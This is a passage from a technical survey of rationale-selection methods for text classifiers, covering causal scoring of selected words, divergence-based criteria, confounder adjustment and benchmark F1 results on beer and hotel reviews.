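A true cause can also fail the test, as advice would in the two shops with opposite preferences. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows that the relation between the label and its observed causes can change when another cause is unobserved. Suppose that, among people with a certain pattern of brain shrinkage, 90% of those who carry some gene have a disease, compared with 50% of those who don't carry it. If 25% of the patients with this pattern carry the gene in one hospital and 75% in another, the disease rate among these patients is 60% in the first hospital and 80% in the second, although the biology is the same in both.

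These weaknesses differ from those of the penalties for counterfactual invariance. In the bookshop example, a penalty needs data from one shop, a record of each review's tone, and a causal graph that shows which form of independence to enforce. A method based on environments needs reviews from several shops in which tone and votes are associated to different degrees, but nobody has to identify tone as the problem, so the method could also remove a dependence on a turn of phrase no analyst had thought of. But if tone and votes are equally strongly associated in every shop, the method will keep using tone, and the developer has no way to exclude it.

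*Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) argues that needing many diverse environments is usually restrictive in practice. It instead uses known transformations that change an input's non-causal features but not its causal ones, so someone must again know which features are causal.

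## Flipping selected words during training

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes causal rationalisation, a way to train a rationale model on a single dataset without separate environments or a record of the nuisance attribute. During training, the method drops selected words one at a time and measures how much each omission lowers the predicted probability of the true label. It rewards the model for selecting words whose omission lowers that probability a lot.

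### Necessary and sufficient causes

The reward comes from a branch of causal inference that asks how likely it is that one event caused another. Judea Pearl defined three such probabilities in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data can reveal about them. For an exposure and a disease, they are:

- the *probability of necessity* (PN), that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure;
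- the *probability of sufficiency* (PS), that someone who was not exposed and stayed healthy would have fallen ill if exposed;
- the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), that a person would fall ill if exposed and stay healthy if not.

As with other counterfactual quantities, data usually give only bounds on these probabilities. Suppose 60% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people fall ill, and there is no confounding. Some people may fall ill only if exposed, and others only if unexposed. PNS is the first group's share of the population. This group must be larger than the second by 40% of the population, so PNS is at least 40%. It could be as high as 60%, if another 20% fall ill only when unexposed. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that the exposure never prevents the disease. The second group is then empty, so PNS is exactly 40%, PN is 40/60, or 67%, and PS is 40/80, or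 50%.

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, apply these ideas to the features that a model extracts from its input. They use PS to measure whether a feature is free of spurious correlation, PN to measure whether it is free of redundancy, and PNS to measure both. In their example, the label indicates whether a photograph shows a dog. Adding a dog's face to a picture without one makes "dog" the right label, so the face has a high PS. Adding grass does not make "dog" the right label, no matter how often dogs and grass appear together, so grass has a low PS. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" has a low PN, because removing one leg removes the feature but leaves a dog in the picture.

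For a model with several features, they also compute each feature's PNS while holding the others fixed. If one feature is a slightly noisy copy of another, the two may score well as a pair, but the copy scores low when the original is held fixed because it adds nothing.

### A score for each selected word

Zhang and colleagues apply this conditional version to the digits of the mask M. Their causal model describes a labeller who reads a text, marks the important words, and then decides on a label from the marked words. Let Y(keep j) be the label this person would give with word j marked, and Y(drop j) the label with word j unmarked and the rest of the mask unchanged. For a text x with true label y, the *conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency* (CPNS) of a selected word j is

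CPNSⱼ = P(Y(keep j) = y and Y(drop j) ≠ y | X = x).

A rationale's score is the geometric mean of its words' scores. Zhang and colleagues chose this over a product because a product would shrink as rationales got longer.

They prove that observable probabilities determine CPNS under three assumptions:

- *consistency*: if the labeller's mask happens to be m, the observed label is the one that setting the mask to m would have produced;
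- *ignorability*: given the text, the mask is independent of the potential labels, so no hidden factor influences both;
- *monotonicity*: dropping a selected word never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Then

CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y | word j kept, X = x) − P(Y = y | word j dropped, X = x),

where the rest of the mask is the same in both terms. Without monotonicity, this difference is only a lower bound. If it is negative, the bound is zero. Monotonicity is doubtful for reviews, since dropping a polite remark from a negative review may well correct a wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues expect violations mainly during training, and use the lower bound for that reason.

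Suppose the word "gorgeous" appears in a favourable review of a beer's appearance. The probability of the true label is 0.90 with the word in the rationale and 0.55 without it, so the word scores 0.35. The predicted label is right with the word 90% of the time and wrong without it 45% of the time. These shares add up to 135%, so both must be true at least 35% of the time. The upper bound is 45%, the smaller of the two shares.

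Suppose the rationale contains both "gorgeous" and "beautiful", and dropping either lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. Each word scores 0.02, although dropping both might lower the probability to 0.50. If the selector discards "beautiful", the score of "gorgeous" rises to 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38. The method therefore favours keeping only one of the two words. This makes the rationale concise but leaves out a word that a human annotator would probably mark.

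Testing every combination of omissions would reveal the pair's importance, but this takes 2ʳ − 1 tests for r selected words, compared with r tests for single omissions. Zhang and colleagues argue that single omissions are an adequate substitute if words interact uniformly across the text. A pair of synonyms among unrelated words violates that condition. They also found that the average score fell as they increased the share of selected words from 1% to 20%, and they advise comparing models only at equal rationale lengths.

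### The training procedure

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The selector samples a mask for each text, using the Gumbel-softmax.
2. The program picks a random subset of the selected words, equal in number to 5% of the text's length.
3. For each word in the subset, it makes a copy of the mask with only that word dropped.
4. The predictor estimates the label's probability from the original rationale and from each shortened one.
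5. The selector and predictor both take a gradient step on the loss.

The loss is

cross-entropy + λ · length penalty − μ · average of log(sⱼ + 1),

where sⱼ is the estimated lower bound for word j and μ is 0.1. The average runs over the words in the random subset.

The 1 inside the logarithm prevents an infinite loss when a score is zero. Zhang and colleagues state that the size of this constant does not affect the optimisation, but it can change which rationale the term ranks higher. For example, suppose one rationale has two words that score 0.35 and 0, and another has two words that both score 0.10. Their geometric means are 0 and 0.10, so the second rationale is better by the original definition. Their averages of log(s + 1) are 0.150 and 0.095, so the first ranks higher during training. With a constant of 1, the term behaves much like an ordinary average, and a rationale can rank well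 even if it pairs a decisive word with a useless one.

The term is also small. A rationale of one word with a score of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.030, and a rationale with two redundant words lowers it by 0.002. This difference is only enough to offset a fall in the true label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.875. Results on beer reviews were similar for μ from 0.01 to 1 and for subsets of 1% to 15% of the text.

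The gradient step also changes the predictor, so training can raise the scores by making the predictor less certain whenever a word is missing. A high score may therefore reflect a predictor that is too sensitive to missing words rather than a better choice of words. Causal rationalisation had the highest average scores of the methods tested on beer reviews, but it was also the only one trained to increase them.

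In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) credit Zhang and colleagues with comparing predictions from the whole document and from the rationale, and credit the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues with perturbing rationales. In the original papers, however, Zhang and colleagues perturb the rationale by dropping words, and Liu and colleagues compare the two predictions.

### Smell and taste again

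In the beer example from the first section, only the smell comment influences the smell label. This example shows when the score can distinguish a cause from a correlate. The table treats each comment as a single word and assumes that both comments and the label are favourable. It also assumes an ideal predictor, which outputs the true probability of the label given whatever text it receives.

| Rationale | Probability of the true label | Score of the smell comment | Score of the taste comment |
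|---|---|---|---|
| smell comment | 0.90 | 0.40 | – |
| taste comment | 0.756 | – | 0.256 |
| both comments | 0.90 | 0.144 | 0 |

The method works well when the rationale contains both comments, because the taste comment then scores zero. When the rationale contains only the taste comment, that comment scores 0.256, because the predictor can do no better than guessing without it.

The causal term can therefore reinforce interlocking. A selector that already picks taste comments is rewarded for continuing to pick them. Switching to smell comments would in principle earn a larger reward, but if the selector and predictor have interlocked on taste, the predictor can only guess from a smell comment. Dropping that comment then doesn't change the prediction, so the comment scores zero.

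This sharpens an objection that Liu and colleagues raised in 2024 against all methods that add a penalty to maximum mutual information. If the penalty's weight is too small, spurious features remain more attractive than irrelevant words. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs the difference between irrelevant words and true causes. Their argument assumes that the penalty ranks spurious features below irrelevant words. In the example, the causal term does the opposite, because an irrelevant word scores zero and a taste comment on its own scores 0.256.

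### A simulation with three features

Zhang and colleagues first tested the score in a simulation. They drew two positively correlated features, X₁ and X₂, from a normal distribution and defined a third, X₃, as X₁ plus noise. The label depended only on X₁ and X₂. To compute a feature's score, they fitted a logistic regression to each combination of features, then refitted it without that feature.

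Over ten repetitions, the pair X₁ and X₂ had the highest average score. On test data from the original distribution, this pair predicted the label as accurately as all three features did, so accuracy alone could not distinguish the pair from the full set. The pair also gave the most accurate predictions on test data in which X₁ and X₂ had a different correlation.

This result supports using the score to detect redundancy, since X₃ is the kind of noisy copy that Wang and Jordan describe. It provides less evidence about the harder case, in which a model has selected a spurious feature and left out the cause. The simulation also refits the model after each removal, whereas in training the same predictor is applied to the shortened rationale without refitting.

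### The punctuation test

The second test resembles the one by Yu and colleagues described in the first section. Zhang and colleagues added a punctuation mark to the start of every beer review in the training and validation sets. They gave 80% of positive reviews a comma and 80% of negative reviews a full stop. The remaining reviews in each group got the other mark. They did not change the test reviews. Every method used BERT for both the selector and the predictor, and selected about 10% of each review.

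The table gives the share of added marks that each method selected in the validation reviews and its accuracy on the test reviews. The "same model without the causal term" is an existing method that uses the same length penalty. The two-predictor model is from Yu and colleagues, and the shared-encoder model uses one network to read the text for both the selector and the predictor.

| Method | Marks selected, smell | Marks selected, palate | Accuracy, smell | Accuracy, palate |
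|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97.4% | 55.7% | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| Same model without the causal term | 97.6% | 23.2% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| Two-predictor model | 60.7% | 39.7% | 82.0% | 73.5% |
| Shared-encoder model | 41.2% | 11.6% | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| INVRAT | 40.3% | 7.2% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Causal rationalisation | 37.9% | 3.0% | 85.0% | 73.0% |

The most informative comparison is between the second row and the last, which differ only in the causal term. Adding this term reduced the share of selected marks from 97.6% to 37.9% for smell and from 23.2% to 3.0% for palate, possibly because a rationale of about nine tokens usually contains some relevant words. The mark is then judged against those words, like the taste comment in the rationale with both comments, rather than alone.

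But even an ideal predictor would give the marks a positive score. The mark depends directly on the label, so it adds information that the smell comment lacks. If a favourable smell comment alone gives a probability of 0.90, adding a comma raises it to 0.973. The comma's score is 0.07 and the comment's is 0.17.

The shared-encoder model selected nearly as few marks for smell as causal rationalisation did, although it has no causal term. INVRAT was even closer, with a gap of 2.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of INVRAT's results. INVRAT may also have been at a disadvantage, because the public dataset has only one score per review, and Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the other scores from the text before constructing environments. The differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because each test set has only 200 reviews.

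Tuning also had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues later retrained the shared-encoder model with other settings and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall against the words that human annotators chose. For smell, a lower learning rate raised F1 from 27.0 to 42.7, above the 37.8 of causal rationalisation, but reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 65.3%. For palate, halving the number of epochs raised F1 from 21.7 to 32.6, above the 23.8 of causal rationalisation, and left accuracy unchanged. They did not report how many marks the retrained versions selected. Liu and colleagues (2023) cite these results as evidence that small changes in hyperparameters can greatly affect rationale models built on pretrained networks.

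The shared-encoder model's results also complicate the case for CPNS as a measure of quality. The model had the lowest average score of all the methods on ordinary reviews, but was among the best at avoiding the added marks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selects words more cautiously and so misses some necessary ones.

### Medical records

Medical data partly motivated the method. The relevant entries in such data may be scattered across years of records, so the main experiments leave out the usual penalty for switching between selected and unselected words. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on identifying patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease, from insurance claims. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Causal rationalisation scored 84.3%, and the three other methods scored 83.3% to 84.2%.

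These data have no human-annotated rationales, so the evidence for better explanations consists of examples. For one patient, the method selected visual field defects, an irregular heartbeat and diabetes, all of which Zhang and colleagues call strong risk factors. The other methods also selected some of these, along with more unrelated entries such as back pain.

### What a dropped word measures

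In the theorem, dropping a word changes the mask but not the text, so the score concerns what the labeller would have concluded if they had not marked the word, rather than if the reviewer had never written it. A labeller who read the whole review but did not mark "not" in "not drinkable" would still know that the beer was undrinkable. But if the selector drops "not", the predictor receives "drinkable" and may reverse its prediction. Wang and Jordan's intervention is closer to the ordinary idea of a cause because it changes the picture itself.

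The labeller is also hypothetical, since nobody marked words in the BeerAdvocate reviews before assigning a score. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the selector's mask in place of the labeller's. But given the full text, the probability of the recorded label is the same whether the selector keeps a word or drops it, so the formula, taken literally, would give every word a score of zero.

The scores are positive only because the predictor never receives the full text. It estimates the probability of the label given the selected words, so the score measures how much a word adds to the prediction made from the other words in the rationale. This is an association, so the taste comment can score 0.256 without influencing the label.

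The predictor may not estimate even this association correctly. Wang and Jordan point out that data determine the relation between input and label only for inputs that occur. In images and text, many features are nearly determined by others, so two models can make the same predictions on all real data but different predictions on an artificial combination of features. A rationale with one word missing may be such a combination.

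In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a randomly selected 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data but did much worse on new reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right when given the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence about the label, and the first predictor had learned accidental patterns rather than the meaning of the text.

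Dropping words does not expose such patterns if the predictor relies on them. Suppose rationale selection has degenerated so that a full stop signals a positive review, and the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.95 with a full stop and 0.50 without one. The full stop then scores 0.45, more than the decisive word "gorgeous" in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier causal methods in general.

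### The cost of extra predictions

The beer reviews average about 90 tokens, so flipping 5% of the tokens adds four or five predictions per review at each training step. Zhang and colleagues also used hotel reviews, which average 709 tokens and need about 35 extra predictions. They excluded beer reviews of more than 120 tokens to keep the computation manageable, and they acknowledge that the method does not scale well to long texts. Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, call it feasible only for very short texts. That is somewhat too strong, because the method was also used on the hotel reviews and the extra predictions are needed only in training. Flipping a smaller random subset would also save time, but each step would then test fewer of the selected words.

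Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping whole clauses or sentences instead, which their theorem allows. This would require far fewer predictions. It would also help with redundant words in the same sentence, because the model would drop "gorgeous" and "beautiful" together, but it would not help with praise that the reviewer repeated in another sentence.

Later work applies the same probabilities to other units. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) computes a lower bound on PNS for each feature in a classifier's last layer, and trains the classifier to give more weight to features with high bounds. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) scores the steps a language model writes before its answer, again assuming monotonicity and no confounding.

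## Comparing the full text with the selected and the remaining text

Testing words by dropping them one at a time takes an extra prediction for each word. Two criteria from another research group need only one comparison per review. *Minimum conditional dependence* compares the prediction from the full text with the prediction from the rationale, and favours rationales for which the two agree. *Maximum remaining discrepancy* compares the prediction from the full text with the prediction from the remaining text, and favours rationales whose removal changes the prediction most. Like causal rationalisation, neither criterion needs environments or a record of the nuisance attribute.

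### Minimum conditional dependence

In the beer example, where only the smell comment influences the smell label, that comment d-separates the taste comment from the label. In 2023, Liu and colleagues turned this observation into a criterion that selects the rationale R leaving the least dependence between the label Y and the remaining text X∖R once R is known.

The supporting theorem assumes that the label does not influence any part of the text. Under that assumption,

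R d-separates X∖R from Y if and only if R contains every part of the text that directly influences Y.

If the rationale leaves out a direct cause of Y, an arrow runs straight from the complement to Y, with no node in between to block it. Conversely, suppose the rationale contains all the direct causes, and take any path from the complement to Y. If the last arrow points into Y, it comes from a direct cause, which is in the rationale and blocks the path. If the last arrow points out of Y, then either Y influences the complement, which the assumption excludes, or the path contains a collider downstream of Y. The collider blocks the path unless the rationale contains it or one of its effects, which the assumption also excludes because Y would then influence the rationale.

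To turn the condition into a loss, Liu and colleagues use the fact that it holds exactly when P(Y | X) = P(Y | R). They measure the gap between the two distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y)),

which is zero only if p and q are identical. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a single predictor f estimates both of them. The two parts of the model have different losses:

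| Part | Loss |
|---|---|
| Predictor | cross-entropy of f(R) with the label + cross-entropy of f(X) with the label |
| Selector | D(f(X) ‖ f(R)) + penalties for length and for scattered words |

Each training round first updates the predictor on the full text and on a fixed copy of the rationale, so no gradient from the label reaches the selector. The program then freezes the predictor and updates the selector to reduce the divergence. In the basic model, by contrast, the prediction error trains both parts.

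### The same optimum as mutual information

Liu and colleagues present their criterion as an alternative to maximum mutual information (MMI). A short derivation, which their paper does not contain, shows that the two have the same optimum when the probabilities are exact. The mask depends only on the text, so averaging the divergence over all texts gives

E[D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | R))] = E[log₂ P(Y | X)] − E[log₂ P(Y | R)]

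= H(Y | R) − H(Y | X)

= I(Y; X) − I(Y; R).

I(Y; X) depends only on the data, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising I(Y; R). In the beer example, the divergence is 0.53 bits for irrelevant words, 0.33 for the taste comment and 0 for the smell comment. Each value is the corresponding MMI loss (1.00, 0.80 and 0.47) minus 0.47, so the differences between rationales stay the same too.

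The criterion therefore also does not exclude degeneration. A selector that encodes the smell comment in the position of a single word, as in the first section, has a divergence of zero even though its rationale leaves out the cause. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns d-separation in the graph, while the loss measures statistical independence. Variables can be independent without being d-separated when one variable is an exact copy of another.

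Any advantage over MMI must therefore come from training. One difference is that, with the predictor frozen, minimising D(f(X) ‖ f(R)) trains the selector to fit f(R) to the full-text prediction instead of the recorded label. In the beer example, one label in ten contradicts the smell comment. On those reviews, the basic model's loss favours words that support the contradictory label, whereas an ideal predictor's full-text prediction still matches the smell comment.

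The predictor's training on full texts probably matters more. When a review contains both comments, the taste comment adds no information beyond the smell comment, so the predictor can learn to use smell and ignore taste. If it still does this when it sees only one of the comments, a taste comment gives it no basis for a prediction and produces a divergence of 0.53 bits, as much as irrelevant words do, while a smell comment produces none. This counteracts interlocking, but only partly, because the predictor also trains on rationales and will learn to use taste comments if the selector keeps supplying them.

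Results with different networks support an explanation based on training. On appearance reviews from a subset with weaker correlations between aspects, the basic model had an F1 score of 72.3 with a small recurrent network but 14.7 with BERT. Minimum conditional dependence scored 80.1 with the recurrent network and 87.1 with BERT. A larger network can represent the true probabilities at least as well, so the basic model's much lower score with BERT suggests a problem with optimisation rather than the criterion. This comparison is less certain because pretrained networks are sensitive to hyperparameters, as discussed in the last section.

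They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that is likewise zero only for identical distributions. This changed F1 by −6.6 to +4.9 points across nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length. The choice of divergence therefore affects the results even when both measures reach zero under the same condition.

### A deliberately skewed selector

To test resistance to degeneration, Liu and colleagues started from a selector that already encoded the label. They trained it to keep a review's first token if the label was positive and drop it if the label was negative. Once its accuracy passed 65%, 70% or 75%, they switched to joint training. The reviews were about palate and came from the subset with weaker correlations. The table gives the F1 score of the final rationales.

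| Accuracy of the initial code | Basic model | Shared-encoder model | Minimum conditional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 65% | 42.7 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| over 70% | 10.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| over 75% | 8.8 | 51.0 | 63.1 |

The basic model's prediction accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6% while its F1 fell from 42.7 to 8.8, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the failure. Minimum conditional dependence was almost unaffected. This may be because it is trained on full texts, and a full review contains its first token whatever the label.

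The test shows that the method can recover from a bad starting point, but not that its criterion has a better optimum. If errors are equally common in both classes, a code that is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19 bits about the label. A good palate comment should carry more, so in principle it would also score higher under MMI. Starting the selector with a nearly perfect code would be a harder test, because the derivation above shows that such a code is close to optimal under both criteria.

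### Length, and labels that influence the text

The theorem guarantees that the rationale includes every direct cause, but the rationale may also include anything else. The full text always satisfies the condition, since it leaves no remaining text. Only the length penalty therefore narrows the selection, and its target may not suit the text. Human annotators marked on average 18.5% of a review as relevant to appearance, 15.6% to smell and 12.4% to palate. In a typical review, a target of 10% is too short to hold all the words marked for any one aspect, while 30% forces the selector to add unmarked words.

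The assumption that labels never influence text is also disputable. Liu and colleagues argue that it holds for most real datasets because people collect the texts before labelling them. Their exceptions include Colored MNIST, where the label determines the colour of the digit. But Veitch and colleagues assume that a star rating influences what the reviewer writes, which makes reviews an exception too.

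In the film example, the mention of Adam Sandler is a collider between genre and rating. The rationale has to include this mention because the rating directly influences it, but including it opens the path between rating and genre. To restore d-separation, the rationale must also include words like "spaceship", which the criterion should exclude because they reflect only the genre.

The proof also assumes that the text contains every direct cause of the label, which is doubtful on BeerAdvocate, where reviewers score the beers from their own experience. Suppose the experience agrees with the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell comment and the score each agree with the experience 90% of the time. Given a favourable smell comment, the probability of a positive score is then 0.82. Adding a favourable taste comment raises this to 0.88, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.63. The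 smell comment alone therefore no longer satisfies the condition, although taste still has no influence on the score.

### Maximum remaining discrepancy

Liu and colleagues (2024) object that minimum conditional dependence still ranks the taste comment above irrelevant words, so a selector that starts on irrelevant words can move to the taste comment. They propose judging a rationale by how removing it changes the prediction. Removing the smell comment changes the prediction, but removing the taste comment or irrelevant words does not if the smell comment is still there.

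The selector therefore maximises D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X∖R)). The same derivation as before shows that the average of this divergence is I(Y; X) − I(Y; X∖R), the information about the label lost by removing the rationale from the text. The table compares the two criteria in the beer example, using exact probabilities.

| Rationale | Full text against rationale, to be minimised (bits) | Full text against complement, to be maximised (bits) |
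|---|---|---|
| irrelevant words | 0.53 | 0 |
| taste comment | 0.33 | 0 |
| smell comment | 0 | 0.33 |
| both comments | 0 | 0.53 |

A selector that picks taste comments thus scores no better than one that picks irrelevant words, and either would gain 0.33 bits by picking smell comments instead. Removing the smell comment loses 0.33 bits rather than the full 0.53 because the remaining taste comment partly substitutes for it.

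The predictor learns to predict the label from the full text and from the complement, while the selector is trained to make the two predictions differ. Training is therefore adversarial, unlike in the basic model, where it is cooperative. Yu and colleagues' comprehensiveness condition also used a network that received the complement, but in addition to a predictor that received the rationale. In the present method, the predictor never receives the rationale during training, so a developer who wants predictions from the selected words alone would have to train another predictor.

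The criterion helps prevent degeneration. The selector scores higher when the complement contains less information about the label, and encoding the label in the choice of removed words could only give the predictor more. Neither MMI nor minimum conditional dependence has this advantage.

The last row of the table shows a weakness, though. Once the selector has removed the smell comment, the taste comment is the best evidence left, so removing it too raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53. Spurious text counts as noise only while the true cause remains in the complement. If the length target allows more text than the smell comment, adding the taste comment scores higher under this criterion than adding irrelevant words. Under MMI and minimum conditional dependence, the two additions score the same.

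The published results are consistent with this. On three beer tasks, maximum remaining discrepancy beat minimum conditional dependence by an average of 4.8 F1 points when rationales were about 10% of the text, 2.1 at 20% and 0.3 at 30%. On three hotel-review tasks, where aspects are less correlated, its lead grew as rationales got longer, from 1.3 to 1.6 to 3.8 points. The support is weak because a 10.4-point gain on palate accounts for most of the beer lead at 10%, and the two sets of reviews differ in other ways.

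### When the decisive statement appears twice

A reviewer may praise the smell in the opening sentence and again at the end. If each remark alone contains all the information about the smell, removing one loses nothing because the other remains. Maximum remaining discrepancy then gives each remark a score of zero, the same as irrelevant words. The score is 0.33 bits only when both are removed, but the penalty for scattered words discourages selecting two distant passages.

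Random sampling of masks leaves a weak signal. If the selector picks each remark independently with probability p, it removes both with probability p², so the expected score is 0.33p². The derivative with respect to p is 0.66p, or about 0.07 when p is 0.1. For a remark that appears only once, the derivative is 0.33, five times as high.

Minimum conditional dependence has the opposite problem. Selecting either remark alone brings the divergence to zero, so the selector can easily find one but gains nothing by adding the other. By the theorem, the rationale should contain both if both influence the label, but here again independence holds without d-separation. One remark may be enough to explain why a review received its label, but deleting all the evidence for the label requires finding both.

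### Adjusting for an unobserved confounder

Taste predicts the smell label only because the brand influences both comments, so an analyst who knew the brand could correct for it directly. *Backdoor adjustment* uses the confounder, here the brand's quality, as the adjustment set. For good brands, the smell label is positive 82% of the time whatever the taste comment says, and for bad brands 18% of the time. With equal numbers of each,

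P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.5,

where T is the taste comment. The unadjusted figure was 0.756, so adjustment removes the whole association.

*Interventional Rationalization* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rationales in a method called Inter-RAT. One of its tasks is predicting a criminal charge from the facts of a case. Descriptions of violence and death often accompany intentional homicide, which is a more common charge than manslaughter. A model may therefore predict intentional homicide for a manslaughter case and overlook the words that indicate negligence.

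Since the confounder is unobserved, Yue and colleagues use the set of possible labels as a proxy for it, assuming that the confounder influences the labels. The model learns one vector per label. For each word, it weights these vectors by their similarity to the word and by how common each label is, then uses the sum to help decide whether to keep the word. The predictor has a similar adjustment, because the selection can include misleading words when its target length is longer than the true rationale.

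Unlike the brand, the smell label does not separate the cases that the adjustment needs to compare, because reviews with the same label can come from good and bad brands. The label is also the outcome that the model predicts. The added term may still help in practice, but the backdoor formula does not guarantee that it removes the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues raised a related objection in 2023, that confounders are extremely hard to measure because datasets usually do not record them.

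### Diminishing returns and representation norms

Repetition also causes difficulties for MMI. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, use the example of a comment that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Either half reveals the sentiment, so a selector that has found one gains little from finding the other. Suppose two sentences each match the label 90% of the time, with independent errors. One of them provides 0.53 bits and both together provide 0.74, so the second adds only 0.21. (Words can also be worth more together than apart, as with "not" and "drinkable".)

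Liu and colleagues measured the effect on smell reviews by replacing some of the words in annotator-marked passages with random words from the rest of the same review. As the share of marked words increased, the loss and accuracy of a trained predictor improved, but more slowly once that share passed 60%. A selector that has found most of a rationale therefore gets little guidance for finding the rest.

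Their alternative borrows a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The predictor's encoder turns a rationale into a vector. A trained network tends to respond strongly along a limited number of directions, so familiar features produce long vectors and unfamiliar ones produce short vectors. The new selector loss is

−log ‖encoder(R)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the vector's length, or *norm*. The predictor still trains on cross-entropy. In the word-replacement experiment, the norm grew faster as the rationale became more complete, just where the improvement in cross-entropy slowed down.

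The norm loss raised F1 by 1.8 to 6.2 points over the basic model on two beer tasks and two hotel tasks, across five random seeds. Adding the usual cross-entropy back to the selector's loss raised F1 by another 0.6 to 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues explain that cross-entropy guides the selector early in training, when it has found few of the right words, and that the norm guides it later.

However, the norm measures only how strongly the network responds to a feature, so it does not distinguish causes from correlates. A predictor trained on taste comments will respond strongly to taste, and the loss could therefore reinforce interlocking. The loss is better suited to completing a rationale that is already on the right subject.

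### Training against an attacker

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) deals with correlations that the selector itself creates, such as a full stop that it keeps only in positive reviews. The method adds an *attacker*, a second selector that picks words from each review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can make it label negative reviews as positive by selecting their full stops. The predictor trains to give every label equal probability on the attacker's selections, while still training normally on the rationales.

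The attacker may also pick genuine evidence, such as a compliment in a negative review. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor still learns to treat compliments as positive if they appear at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, compliments are equally common in both, so half of the predictor's training examples with a compliment have a target of 1 and half have a target of 0.5. The predictor then learns to output 0.75, which still gives the right label but with less confidence than the evidence warrants.

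The attacker's success rate on beer reviews was very high against the basic model and fell to about 50% after the predictor had trained against the attacker. Liu and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that the basic predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But some of the attacker's success may have come from selecting real opinions that go against the label, since reviews often contain both praise and complaints.

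The method offers less protection against correlations already in the data. Suppose the selector always passes on the taste comment, and the attacker picks it whenever it contradicts the smell label. For a favourable taste comment, the predictor's average target falls only from 0.756 to

(0.756 × 1 + 0.244 × 0 + 0.244 × 0.5) / 1.244 = 0.71.

Taste therefore remains a useful predictor, and the selector still has a reason to choose it.

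The measured gains also vary between papers. In the original experiments, the attacker improved the basic model's F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points across nine beer settings, but all used the same random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports gains of only 0.3 to 1.8 points on two beer tasks and two hotel tasks, averaged over five seeds at a rationale length of about 15%.

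## What the rationale benchmarks show

Researchers compare rationale methods mainly on two collections of online reviews in which people have marked the relevant text. Each method gets one score per task, but the scores depend heavily on who ran the baseline and which network they used.

### The reviews and the score

BeerAdvocate has three separate tasks, in which a model predicts whether a reviewer liked a beer's appearance, smell or palate. In the original version, each task has more than 200,000 training reviews, and 85 to 94% of them are positive. Researchers usually draw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from this set. HotelReview, which comes from TripAdvisor, has tasks on a hotel's location, service and cleanliness.

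Only the test reviews have human annotations. Plyler and Chi write that the creators of the beer dataset labeled each sentence in about 1,000 reviews with the aspect or aspects it discusses. Another team annotated about 200 hotel reviews per aspect.

*Precision* (P) is the share of selected words that the annotators marked, and *recall* (R) is the share of marked words that the model selected. The *F1 score* combines them as 2PR/(P + R). If a model selects a share s of the text and the annotators marked a share g, F1 cannot exceed 2 · min(s, g)/(s + g). For appearance, annotators marked 18.5% of the words, so a model that selects 10% can reach an F1 of at most 20/28.5, or 70.2%, even if every word it selected was marked.

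### Scores with small recurrent networks

The table gives F1 in percent for models that use GRUs, a kind of small recurrent network, and select about 10% of the text. INVRAT uses environments, and Inter-RAT adjusts for a proxy of the confounder. The top row is calculated with the formula above for a selection of exactly 10%. The first row of basic-model scores comes from the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, and the remaining scores come from the same group's 2024 paper.

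| Method | Beer: appearance | Beer: smell | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 70.2 | 78.1 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Basic model, cited in 2023 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 | – | – | – |
| Basic model, rerun in 2024 | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 | – | – | – |
| Inter-RAT | 54.6 | 51.1 | 40.2 | 36.4 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
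| Minimum conditional dependence | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 36.6 |

Maximum remaining discrepancy has the best score in every column, but on hotels it leads the rerun basic model by only 1.0 to 3.2 points. On cleanliness, a method not in the table that adds noise to the selected words scored higher, at 37.6.

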